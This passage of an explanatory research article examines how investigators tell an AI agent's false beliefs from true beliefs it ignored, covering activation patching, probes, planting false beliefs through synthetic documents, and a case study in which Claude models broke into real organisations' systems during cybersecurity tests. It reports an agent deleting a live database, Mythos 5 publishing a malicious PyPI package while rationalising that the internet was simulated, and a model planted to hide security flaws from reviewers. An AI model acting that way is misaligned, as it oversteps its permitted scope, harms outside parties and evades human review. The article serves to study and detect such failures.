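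That conclusion depends on the belief readings, because adding a fact to the text can also change the behaviour of an agent that already represented the fact but wasn't using it. Sobotka and colleagues found that models' moves responded more strongly to beliefs written into the prompt than to the same beliefs decoded from their activations, though this did not consistently earn the models more points. If the agent stops deleting orders-tmp after reading the added sentence, it may have held a false belief before, or it may have held the true belief without using it.

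Okcu and colleagues made two kinds of changes to the text. In the first, they combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move. The model then gave an average probability of 60–67% to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning, and only 13–17% to its original move. In the other, they added a sentence claiming that a second look at the grid showed that another move was correct. The table gives the share of 201 cases in which the model switched to that move.

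| Probability of the model's eventual move before the edit | Switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100% |
| 70% to 85% | 92.5% |
| 85% to 95% | 90.0% |
| 95% or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time, so the suggestion's effect came from its content. These edits show that the model's decision depends heavily on the text it has written so far. They are much weaker evidence about its beliefs, because the added sentence named a move instead of correcting a fact. In the orders-tmp case, the equivalent edit would be "the right step here is to ask the engineer", which might stop the deletion whatever the agent believed about the database. An edit that tests a belief should state only the fact and leave the agent to work out what follows. Anthropic also edited transcripts when it investigated the 2026 break-ins.

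### Steering and swapping activations

Any text edit that changes a belief also gives the agent something new to read. Editing the activations avoids this, for example by steering with the weights of a probe for "live". Steering with a random vector of the same size serves as a control, since any large disturbance may change what the model does.

Swapping takes activations from a real run instead of constructing a direction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure, which for orders-tmp would go as follows:

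1. Prepare two logs that differ in one fact, for example a line that gives the shop's database as orders-tmp in one and orders-old in the other. Check that the agent asks first with the former and deletes orders-tmp with the latter.
2. Run the model on the log that makes it careful, and save its activations at chosen tokens and layers.
3. Run it on the other log, replacing the activations at those places with the saved ones.
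4. See whether the agent now asks first.

If copying activations from the careful run into the careless run makes the agent act carefully, those activations were sufficient to restore that behaviour. If copying in the opposite direction makes the agent delete the database, the activations that were replaced were necessary for its caution. Both tests cover only what differs between the two logs, so if the logs also differ in the database's name, the name may cause the change in behaviour.

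Okcu and colleagues tried both steering and swapping activations at the last 12 tokens of the model's reasoning. Steering towards a chosen move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Swapping a small part of the activations never produced the intended move, while swapping all of them at those tokens did so in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. Yet a readout of the same activations predicted fairly well how settled the model's choice was, with a rank correlation of 0.77.

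### Why a failed edit proves little

Okcu and colleagues say plainly that these failures do not show that the model makes no use of the information. The edits were also aimed at moves, and the readout measured how settled the decision was, so the experiment did not test whether any particular belief about the grid affected the model's choice. Several other things can make an edit fail even when the model relies on the information:

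- The model may have the same information elsewhere. Its reasoning had a median length of 1,480 tokens, so an edit to the last 12 leaves most of the text for it to draw on.
- The action may need two things at once. Suppose an agent asks first only if it represents both that a database is live and that deletion is permanent. If it represents neither, copying in "live" alone changes nothing.
- Either of two things may be enough. If the agent would ask because of a settings file or because of a colleague's message, overwriting what it took from the file leaves the message to do the same work.
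- Other parts of the network may compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that become active when a researcher disrupts the usual ones, and cite a study in which they made up for about 70% of the lost effect.
- The direction may be wrong. A probe can find a pattern that accompanies a belief without finding the part of the activations that later layers use.

Copying from the careful run to the careless one can miss information that works only in combination with other information. Copying in the other direction can miss information if something else in the run can substitute for it. An investigator should try both directions before concluding anything from a failure.

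It also helps to show that steering can work on the model being tested. Okcu and colleagues did not know of a steering direction that worked in gpt-oss-20b. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, found one in each of two other small models. They trained a probe to predict whether the model was about to call a tool, such as a calculator, and steered along the probe's direction. This corrected between 66% and 100% of the cases in which a model had called a tool unnecessarily or failed to call one it needed.

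Editing a belief can also change a model's output. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* describes six open models that read long strings of letters generated by a process with hidden states. Probes recovered the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states. When the researchers edited the part of the activations that the probes read to represent unrelated probabilities, the models became much worse at predicting the next letter. When the edits inserted suitable probabilities, the models predicted about as well as they did unedited. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also shifted models' answers by strengthening the belief the models had not acted on. But predicting a letter or answering a factual question takes far fewer steps than cleaning up a server, so an edit that works in such a task may still fail in an agent.

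A successful edit can also mislead. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for? (2023)*, a direction can combine two unrelated parts, one that differs between the two runs but doesn't affect the output, and another that can affect the output but normally plays no role in the task. Swapping activations along this direction changes the model's behaviour through a mechanism it doesn't normally use. If steering towards "live" stops the deletion, an investigator should therefore check that it also makes the agent back up and encrypt orders-tmp, as a real change of belief would.

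### Working out the better action and not taking it

In some experiments the model writes down the right answer and then does something else, so the mismatch is visible without a probe. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 27B a set of buttons with unknown average rewards and 50 presses to earn as much as possible. They told it to use a standard algorithm that scores each button by its average reward so far, plus a bonus if it has rarely been pressed. The model had to write out the algorithm, calculate the scores and then choose.

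The model identified the button with the highest score in 87% of its written calculations. Even when the calculation was right, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and in 58% of cases it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives this figure as 64%). The model could carry out the calculation, but it may not have believed that the algorithm's choice was best. It had been told to use the algorithm, and it may have expected a familiar button to give a higher reward.

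*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs (2026)* suggests that such gaps can also arise because models are bad at choosing at random, even when they have worked out the right probabilities. This could matter in games where the best strategy is to be unpredictable. It explains less here, since the algorithm usually picks out a particular button, and it doesn't explain why an agent would delete something when asking first is clearly better.

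Two repairs helped. Smaller Gemma models explored more and earned more reward after reinforcement learning on their own reasoning. The 27B model nearly matched the algorithm when it had to try every button once at the start. A similar rule on a server could make the agent open the configuration file before any deletion, even if it sees no need to.

Letting a model reason before it acts can also narrow the gap. *From Knowing to Acting (2026)* compares two rates: how often models correctly judge that they need a tool but don't use it, and how often they do the reverse. In tasks that always required a tool, the difference between these rates was 42.6 percentage points for a version of Qwen3-235B that answered directly and 2.0 points for the version that reasoned first. This fits the drop Okcu and colleagues measured in the grid.

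*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) found that reasoning does not remove the problem in longer tasks. It tested four more recent models, each of which managed an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks while hidden problems such as port congestion or a failing supplier came and went. Every week, the model had to write down what it thought was happening before it placed an order. Its total cost was then scored against those of two programs. A score of 0 matched a program that ignored all the warning signs and kept stock at a fixed target. A score of 1 matched a program that received the same information as the model, updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule and chose the action that was cheapest across about 200 simulated futures. In one run, the first program spent $9,101, the second spent $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539, which gave the model a score of 562/2,169, or 0.26.

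| Model | Hidden problems it named | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

All four models detected the problems about equally well, usually within a week, but two of them did worse than a program that didn't detect them at all. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models mostly fail at acting on what they know. But their reference program was given the exact odds of each problem starting and ending, while the models had only a description in words, so part of the gap between them may come from what the models didn't know.

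An agent can also name a problem correctly but hold a false belief about its consequences. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 had been out of stock for two weeks and recognised that the port was congested. It still ordered nothing by sea, because it had 104 units in transit and thought more would be too many. Those units were delayed by the same congestion. Deb and Krishnan present this as a failure to act on a correct diagnosis, but the model may equally have been wrong about how soon the units would arrive. Their grader checked only whether the model had named the congestion.

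Counting mentions can also exaggerate the gap because a model can list an option without believing that it is the right one. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models (2026)* reports that in 3.1% to 9.1% of cancer treatment questions, a model's reasoning mentioned the right next step but its final decision did not follow it. This often happened when guidelines allowed several treatments and the model listed them all, then asked for more information.

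Probes can also make a false belief look like a true belief that goes unused. Cheng and colleagues counted a tool as necessary if the model got a question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. On arithmetic questions, the four models' use of a calculator failed to match this need in 26.5% to 54.0% of cases. A probe could often recover the need from the activations even when the model acted wrongly, and they conclude that most of the errors occur because the models fail to act on what they know. But they trained the probe to predict the true need, so it may have learned to recognise long or difficult sums that the model itself wrongly took to be easy.

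The models' own answers leave that possibility open. When the researchers asked them whether they needed a calculator, their answers correlated weakly with the true need (between 0.07 and 0.23) but matched what they then did in 80% to 98% of cases. Models acting on false beliefs about their own abilities would produce this pattern, but so would models that stuck to an answer they had just given, and being asked changed their decision in 18% to 49% of cases. The repair that Cheng and colleagues tested works whichever explanation is right. When software used the probe's reading to force or block the tool call, Qwen3-8B's share of wrong decisions on arithmetic fell from 41.6% to 9.4%.

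### From test results to a diagnosis

Three tests together can separate most of the explanations for the orders-tmp deletion. In the first, the investigator gives copies of the agent other tasks, such as choosing which databases to back up. In the second, copies resume from just before the deletion with only the true fact added. In the third, copies get no new fact, only an instruction to compare the likely results of deleting and asking. Each test needs many runs and a control sentence, and the investigator compares how often the agent deletes the database.

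Activation readings can support the results in the first column below. The table omits failed attempts at steering or swapping because they are compatible with every row. Runs in which the agent knows how many databases are live can confirm a diagnosis of odd values.

| How the agent treats orders-tmp in other tasks | After it reads the true fact | After it compares its options | Likely diagnosis | Repair |
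|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a test copy | Stops deleting it | Still deletes it | A false belief | A clear label, or a check of the configuration file |
| As probably a test copy, with some precautions | Stops deleting it | Asks first | A mistaken belief, with doubt that it did not use | A clear label and a required comparison before deletions |
| As live, and protects it | May stop deleting it | Asks first | A true belief that went unused | A required comparison, or confirmation by a person |
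| As live, but gives it up for small gains | Still deletes it | Still deletes it | Odd values | Retraining, and permissions that rule out the deletion |
| No differently from databases of either kind | May stop, because it now has a belief | Varies | No belief about whether it is live | A forced look-up before deletions, and training that includes live databases |
| Inconsistently from run to run | Varies | Varies | Undetermined | Confirmation by a person until further tests settle the cause |

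## Testing detection methods on planted false beliefs

After a real accident, nobody knows for certain what the agent believed, so researchers can't confirm a diagnosis. They therefore have to test detection methods on agents in which they have planted false beliefs, and on similar agents without those beliefs. They can plant a belief by training the model on documents that contain a false claim, or by putting misleading evidence in the agent's environment without changing the model.

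The two approaches suit different errors. Documents can give a model a false general belief, such as that the Prisma option from the emptied website database case only reads data. A misleading settings file can give it a false belief about a single situation, such as which database is live.

### Training on false documents

In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) start with a detailed description of a world in which the false claim is true, and extract the key facts from that description. For each fact, a language model lists kinds of documents that might mention it, such as news articles or textbooks, then plans, writes and revises individual documents. The researchers train the model under study on about 40,000 of these documents, as if they were more of its original training text. Documents for planting the Prisma error could include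 manual pages, tutorials and forum answers that all treat the option as harmless.

Wang and colleagues count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in many contexts. They use four tests:

- a multiple-choice question about the topic, which may not offer the true answer
- a multiple-choice question that offers both the true and the false answer
- an open question, with another model judging which version the reply fits
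- a comparison, in which the model reads descriptions of the true and false worlds and reasons about which is more likely to be real.

The comparison, which shows the model both the true and false versions of a claim, is the hardest test to pass. After training on documents that said gravity weakens with the cube of distance, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the cube to solve a physics problem. But it recognised the claim as false when it saw the correct version beside it.

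The training can also change beliefs other than the intended one. *what happens when you train models on false facts* reports that planting one claim in a 3-billion-parameter model also shifted unrelated beliefs, while those beliefs were more stable in an 8-billion-parameter model. A detector could succeed by picking up these side effects instead of the planted belief. Researchers can control for this by training a second copy of the model on the same number of documents about something true.

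### Which planted beliefs resemble genuine ones

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured how deeply models hold planted beliefs. They planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B and compared three ways of planting them: training on documents, stating the claim in the prompt, and editing the weights directly. They tested whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it maintains the claim under scrutiny, and whether its activations represent the claim like a true statement.

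One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at that temperature. Models used the false claims in such tasks after document training or prompting, but mostly did not after direct editing.

The researchers challenged the planted beliefs by telling the model that it had just been trained on something false, asking it to find errors in text that agreed with the false claim, and having another model argue against the claim for four turns. Beliefs planted by training on documents mostly survived, except for some of the most implausible, while prompted models often gave theirs up. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference to document-trained beliefs in Qwen3 32B.

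A standard truth probe, trained on ordinary true and false statements, did not detect this difference. It usually classified the planted claim as true and the original fact as false for both prompted and document-trained models. An investigator who relied on it would get the same result for a belief that survives a long argument and one that the agent drops when challenged.

For a stricter test, the researchers therefore planted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 unplanted facts to the test set. They trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of these topics and tested them on the remaining one. If a probe can't pick out a planted falsehood this way, the activations contain no general direction that the probe can use to separate the falsehood from real knowledge.

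| Kind of false claim | Example | Result of the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | All resembled true statements |
| An event before the data ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Three of five resembled true statements |
| A subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | The probes detected them |
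| An obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | The probes detected them |

A probe that detects a planted claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. Slocum and colleagues found that one of these probes relied partly on how normal a statement seemed, and that the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, so the probe may have recognised the documents' style. Plausible claims are better for testing a detector anyway, because the mistakes behind real accidents tend to be plausible. An agent is more likely to believe that orders-tmp is temporary than that gravity follows a cube law.

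### Is the model only playing along?

A writer on the forum LessWrong argues that tests like Wang and colleagues' can't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that acts as if it did. The writer trained Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents stating that honey spoils quickly, and largely reproduced the earlier results. The writer then told the original model, without this training, to pretend that the claim was true, and it scored 100% on all four tests. Its scores stayed at or near 100% when the writer added either a warning that it had just learned something false or a description of the true facts.

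One reply is that a pregnancy test is still useful even though someone can fool it by adding hormones to the sample. The author accepts this for ordinary models, which usually answer direct questions honestly. The reply is less reassuring for planted beliefs, because a researcher who keeps adjusting the training until the scores rise may end up indirectly telling the model to pretend to hold the belief.

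In one of their own experiments, Wang and colleagues instructed a model to hide security flaws in code, and planted the claim that human reviewers always skip code below a comment such as "ignore the below code". The model sometimes added these comments to its code, even though it almost always recognised the claim as false when it compared the two versions of the claim. It may have believed the claim until it made that comparison, or it may never have believed it and only acted as if it did.

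The LessWrong author proposed using harmful beliefs to distinguish real belief from pretence. A model that is only pretending should stop when the pretence would hurt someone, whereas a model that believes the claim sees no harm. The author trained a model on documents which said that bleach is an effective sports drink, then had users ask whether they could drink it undiluted. None of the methods made the model say yes often. It did so most often when instructed to pretend, at about 20%, which was more than after the document training that was supposed to produce real belief.

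This does not answer the objection. A commenter pointed out that the document-trained model also scored low on two of the ordinary tests, so it may never have believed the claim that the experiment was trying to detect. The commenter suggested planting a claim that is harmless by itself but dangerous in combination with something else, such as that uranium is lighter than air, and then asking whether it is safe to jump off a building on a uranium surfboard. The author also found that another model, R1, kept complying with harmful requests when the prompt explicitly labelled the scenario as fiction, so the prospect of harm doesn't reliably stop a model from playing along. The idea is still worth developing, but it needs a model that clearly believes the claim and passes the test, and a model that is clearly pretending and fails it.

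In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) looked inside the model for signs of pretence. To make Qwen3-8B believe any claim placed in a marked part of the prompt, they trained it on documents about thousands of false claims, putting each document's claim in that part of the prompt, before the document. They counted an answer as showing belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions about new claims, the share of answers showing belief rose from 9% in the original model to 86% after training on 10,000 claims, but it was lower when users challenged the model.

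They also used a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write later. For the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the lens's output far more often when the prompt contained a false claim than when it contained a true one. For the trained model, they appeared about as rarely as with true claims. This is evidence that the trained model was not internally representing the claim as false while acting as if it were true, though a model might also act that way without representing the claim as false.

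A further round of training rewarded the model for acting on the claim without naming its source, even in its reasoning. The belief rate rose again, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the source. They don't say that the model believed claims about its own situation at all, and those claims are the closest to an agent's mistakes about a server.

### Misleading the agent through its environment

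Researchers can plant a false belief without extra training by putting false information in the agent's environment. The information can be in an ordinary file rather than in a statement that the model might read as an instruction to pretend. A simple way to do this is to give the agent an outdated list of files. In *ERRAND* (2026), agents work from a briefing of checkable facts, such as whether a path exists or a command accepts a certain option. These facts can become false and later true again, so researchers have to record whether they are true when the agent acts. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes an error that would suit such a test, in which an agent keeps writing queries for a database's old layout after someone renames the columns. Some of these queries fail, but others silently return wrong results.

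*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) tests whether an agent relies on its memory of a file instead of the file's current contents. Software changes a name, date or number in the file, then restores the original as soon as the agent has read it. After that, the false version exists only in the agent's log. If the agent's answer matches the altered file, the agent probably relied on its earlier reading. In the paper's tasks, the agent answers questions from documents, but the same method would work with a settings file that briefly names the wrong database.

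Whether such a change leaves the agent with a false belief depends on the agent and the software. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) had agents book clinic appointments whose location changed after the agents had seen it. The table gives the number of successful bookings by Claude Opus 5.

| What the agent saw before confirming | Successes |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to check, with a link to the original page | 2 of 16 |
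| The new location | 15 of 16 |

The first and last rows may make a useful pair for testing a detector, because the environment changes in the same way in both and only the agent's information differs. But in a similar task with insurance claims, Opus 5 checked the changed policy unprompted and succeeded 10 times out of 10, so it would have been wrong to label any of those runs "false belief" simply because the environment had changed.

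Before running any agent, Kadu and colleagues check that the change happens once, after the agent's software has served the old value, and alters nothing else. They also check that a scripted program can still complete the task and that the grader rejects deliberately wrong results. During the run, they record which information reached the model, but note that this doesn't show the model understood it. Their checks caught only 25 of 39 corrupted records from outside the project, compared with 4 for simpler log checks.

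Testing a detector on a planted false belief also requires comparison cases. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compares agents that get correct evidence, misleading evidence or none. In the orders-tmp example, the settings file could correctly name orders-tmp as the shop's database, wrongly name another database, or be missing. A detector that reports "test copy" equally often in all three cases is probably responding to the database's name rather than the agent's belief.

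Some test runs should also contain the truth in the log. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 68 of the runs it studied (72%), the log already contained evidence against the agent's mistake before the symptom appeared. In 41 of those 68 runs, no agent mentioned that evidence. Such runs are a hard test for a probe because it may detect the overlooked evidence instead of the agent's belief.

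### Why the labels remain uncertain

Researchers need evidence that an agent holds a false belief even when they have planted it carefully. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Only some of the difficulties they describe apply to sincere errors.

One difficulty is deciding whether a misleading act is strategic. A stick insect fools predators without intending to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may likewise be following a reflex. Researchers who study sincere errors don't have to establish an intention to deceive, but they still have to distinguish beliefs from reflexes, because training a model on false documents could produce a habit of deletion instead of a belief about databases.

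The problem of role-play applies almost unchanged to tests that plant false beliefs. Smith and colleagues showed several models the prompts from MASK, a test of honesty, and asked whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. Larger and newer models mostly found them implausible, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. An agent might similarly recognise a server as fake and delete orders-tmp because no real customer could lose anything. Its belief about the server would be true, but a researcher who looked only at the deletion would attribute it to the planted false belief.

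Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it was very hard to convince it otherwise, but asking it to stop role-playing almost always worked with the MASK characters. This complicates deception research, because an apparent lie may be sincere, but it also gives researchers a way to plant sincere errors for study. For either purpose, they should measure the belief in copies of the run itself.

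Questioning is more useful for finding sincere errors than lies, because a mistaken agent has no reason to conceal its mistake. Reasoning text is less useful. It can give clear labels for deception that the model admits to, but Smith and colleagues warn that a detector tested only on those cases may have learned to recognise the admission rather than the deception. A detector of silent beliefs has the same problem if every confirmed example comes from an agent that stated its belief, for example by writing "this is a test copy".

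They also point out that researchers check whether an agent holds a planted belief with the same methods they would use for any other belief. This can make validation circular. If researchers use one probe to label which agents hold the belief, a second probe's agreement with those labels on the same activations is weak evidence that either probe is right. To test an activation detector, researchers should base the labels mainly on what copies of the agent do in other tasks.

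### How many alarms would be right

A detector that does well on planted examples can still be wrong most of the time in use. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 rest on a false belief. A detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Rests on a false belief | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

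Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or 15%, are right. In a test with 100 examples of each kind, the same detector would raise 95 alarms and 90 would be right. If *π* is the share of actions that rest on a false belief, *c* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of other actions it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are right is

*πc* / (*πc* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

Catching every false belief would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 15% to 17%. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 0.9% of normal actions would raise it to about half. A detector for rare errors should therefore be judged largely by how rarely it flags normal actions, and measuring that takes many normal examples. If it flags none of 300 independent normal examples, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean 99 false alarms in 9,900 normal actions.

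Checking only dangerous actions, such as irreversible ones, also helps. Suppose 1,000 of the actions are irreversible and 50 of those rest on a false belief. The detector would then raise about 93 alarms, of which 45 would be correct. This approach would miss false beliefs behind reversible actions, but the resulting mistakes are easier to repair. A second detector could re-examine the alarms, but this would help only if its errors differed from those of the first.

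Whether 15% is good enough depends on how the alarms are used. Looking up a database in a settings file 585 times takes software little time and would prevent up to 90 mistakes. But an investigator who treated each alarm as proof of what an agent believed would be wrong 495 times.

### What a validation report should contain

A reader should be able to judge from the report whether the detector would work on their own agent. That requires:

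- the exact false belief, how the researchers planted it, and how many runs they excluded because it didn't take hold
- the evidence that the remaining agents held the belief just before they acted, from a source other than the detector, and how often they stated it in their text
- results for agents with a true belief, no belief, an instruction to pretend, and contrary evidence that they overlooked
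- for document training, results for a copy trained on true documents, and for a misleading environment, proof that the change happened on time and that the task remained solvable
- the numbers of correct detections, misses and false alarms at a threshold fixed in advance, with their margins of error, counted by run if several actions come from the same one
- results on kinds of false belief, tasks and models that played no part in building the detector
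- the score of a capable model that reads only the log, to show what the detector adds
- an estimate of how common false beliefs are in real use, where that estimate comes from, and the share of alarms that would then be right
- whether anyone trained the model to score well on the detector or on the tests used for the labels.

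## A full investigation: did Claude believe the internet was simulated?

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*). In each test, the model had to find a secret piece of data on a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the simulation, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

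Anthropic took back much of this on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now described Claude's reasoning as biased towards the conclusion that the internet was simulated, and Claude's actions as reckless. It had also found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed.

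The change followed further tests rather than a major new finding in the logs. Anthropic had already reported in July that Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, considered that it might be attacking real systems and then persuaded itself that it was not. By September, the company had also questioned copies of the models, resampled edited transcripts and examined activations.

Mythos 5 wrote many times that its surroundings were simulated, so if it believed this, the false belief was stated. Its case tests whether a model that keeps stating a false belief really holds it. Claude Opus 4.7's mistake was closer to an unstated false belief. It knew that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack the company.

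### What Mythos 5 did

Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. The model took well over a thousand actions to get the package published, including attempts to open accounts under various email addresses and a search for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour.

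Mythos 5's belief that its environment was simulated was true at first, because the exercise network was artificial. It became false around action 30, when the model found a way onto the real internet. At action 81, the model wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it noted that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be wrong, then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. According to Anthropic's July account, its reasons were that it did not recognise the organisations vouching for the websites' identities, though these were genuine, and that the computers' clocks showed 2026.

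After that, the model interpreted new evidence to fit the same conclusion. When security companies' scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise. It never systematically tested whether the internet was real. Anthropic found five places where the model responded to signs that the internet was real by noting that its next step would work either way. It wasn't considering a harmful action in any of them, so they may reflect a practical attitude to tools rather than indifference to victims.

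### The same evidence in and out of context

To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognise the signs it had dismissed, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the run in isolation. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It had described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

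The model could therefore read the evidence correctly, but the comparison exaggerates its bias. The copies had to answer a question that the original model often never considered. They also lacked the earlier context, including the assurance that there was no internet access, which gave the original model a good reason to start confident.

We can use Bayes' rule to estimate how much evidence it would take to outweigh the prompt. Suppose the prompt justified odds of 99 to 1 that everything was simulated, and each new output was twice as likely to appear if the internet was real as if it was simulated. Seven independent outputs would multiply the odds on "real" by 2⁷, or 128, making "real" the more likely answer. The run contained hundreds of outputs, but they were not independent, since someone who builds one convincing fake website may build many. Anthropic had also pointed out in July that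 such exercises often include realistic details. Still, few exercise designers would build a working imitation of a registry, its email checks and the outside companies that scan it. A fairer comparison would give the copies the original prompt along with each output.

### What the model admitted when asked

Anthropic also stopped the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, around action 70, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might. This share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400, although evidence that its actions might affect real systems had been mounting.

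Some of the changes came at compactions, when software replaces the earlier part of a long log with a summary. Acknowledgement dropped to nearly nothing after one compaction, around action 870, and jumped to about 40% after another, around action 1,690. The drop could happen if the summary records a guess as an established fact, and the jump if the summary leaves out the arguments for a guess. An investigator should read each summary and question the model before and after the compaction.

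The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question described the answer as a private note (27% of the time, against 13% normally). Just after dangerous actions, the rate was 13%, against 17% after other actions. Anthropic calls both effects small, but takes the effect of privacy to suggest that the model holds back concerns when communicating with people. The private framing may instead have led the model to think it had something to confess, or encouraged it to mention risks it considered remote.

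When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. In one exchange, it had put the probability that its target was real at 5%, but when challenged, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less. In 56% of such cases, it retreated to certainty that everything was simulated, and in only 7% did it stop or scale back its plans. Anthropic argues that contradictory answers cannot all be honest reports of what the model believed. But they could be honest if the model had no settled estimate and produced a new one for each question.

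Even if Claude sincerely believed there was only a 5% chance that the internet was real, the upload would still have been reckless. Claude had said that it would not take this step against a real target, and a 5% chance of attacking strangers is ample reason to stop and check.

### Signs of reality, and a plain statement of it

The resampling experiments tested whether the stated belief affected the model's actions. The investigators re-ran five turns from action 58, before the model had done anything harmful, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to the upload. In some runs they added signs that the systems were real, such as genuine-looking certificate details, and in others they added signs that the systems were fake.

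At action 67, signs of reality increased how often the model wrote that its target might be real, from about 11% of runs to 88%. Whichever signs it saw, the model kept acting outside the exercise in about 45% of runs at action 67 and in roughly 74% to 89% at action 58. Anthropic concludes that awareness of possible harm was not enough to deter the model.

But the added signs may never have removed the false belief. A model can write that its target might be real and still think this unlikely. When the investigators asked after the re-runs whether the actions might affect real people or systems, the model acknowledged that they might in only 17% of its answers, compared with 10% without the added signs. The margins of error overlap. If most copies still thought that nobody would be harmed, their unchanged behaviour does not show that the belief had no effect on what they did.

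A blunter edit did change the behaviour. The investigators added a line to the latest tool output saying that the server was live on the public internet and was not a replica. Uploads by the original route fell to zero. In 22% of the runs, the model instead looked for a simulated way to upload the package, which suggests that whether a target was real or simulated affected its behaviour once it had been told which it was.

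That result fits a false belief, but a separate experiment shows that a reminder can also stop Mythos 5 without correcting any belief. The investigators inserted a message telling the model to touch only the systems named in its task, with no information about whether anything was real. The model stopped in 90% of runs when this reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% when it had taken one turn since, 45% after two turns, and 40% after three. It never stopped without the reminder. Anthropic suspects that this momentum, the model's tendency to continue what it was already doing, also affected how it interpreted evidence. The line about the live server came immediately before the model's next action, so the investigators should also test whether the line still has an effect after three more turns.

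### Possible doubts in the activations

Anthropic then looked for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down. The model explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into written descriptions, gave a "this is real" signal where the surrounding text contained no such doubt. The T-lens, which scores activations for single words, also found traces of "probably", "perhaps" and similar words at 11.6% of positions in sentences calling the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

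The company treats these results as weak evidence, given the known limits of both tools. The word "real" is also ambiguous. According to one NLA description, the agent had confirmed that a real payment page had loaded. "Real" could mean that the page belonged to the actual payment company, or just that it was a working page rather than an error message. It would help to know how often NLAs give the same signal when a model works in an environment that really is simulated.

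A related search looked for rationalisation in answers where Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. A stable signal appeared in 103 of 2,430 answers, or 4%. Some of the NLA's descriptions mentioned building a justification for continuing. Anthropic itself offers an innocent explanation. The model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated and would probably have continued the task, so the NLA may simply have described the text.

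The evidence best fits a convenient assumption: Mythos 5 worked as if the internet were simulated and showed little interest in finding out whether that was false. A firm, carefully formed belief fits poorly, given the early admissions and the shifting probabilities. Lying has the least support, because the investigators found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and it abandoned its original route when a plain statement left no room for doubt. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

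The company also says that it trusts the written reasoning and the answers to questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them than interpreting resampling results or activations. But its mistake in July came from relying on the written reasoning alone. For every method, the company used language models to classify much of the material, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than individual percentages.

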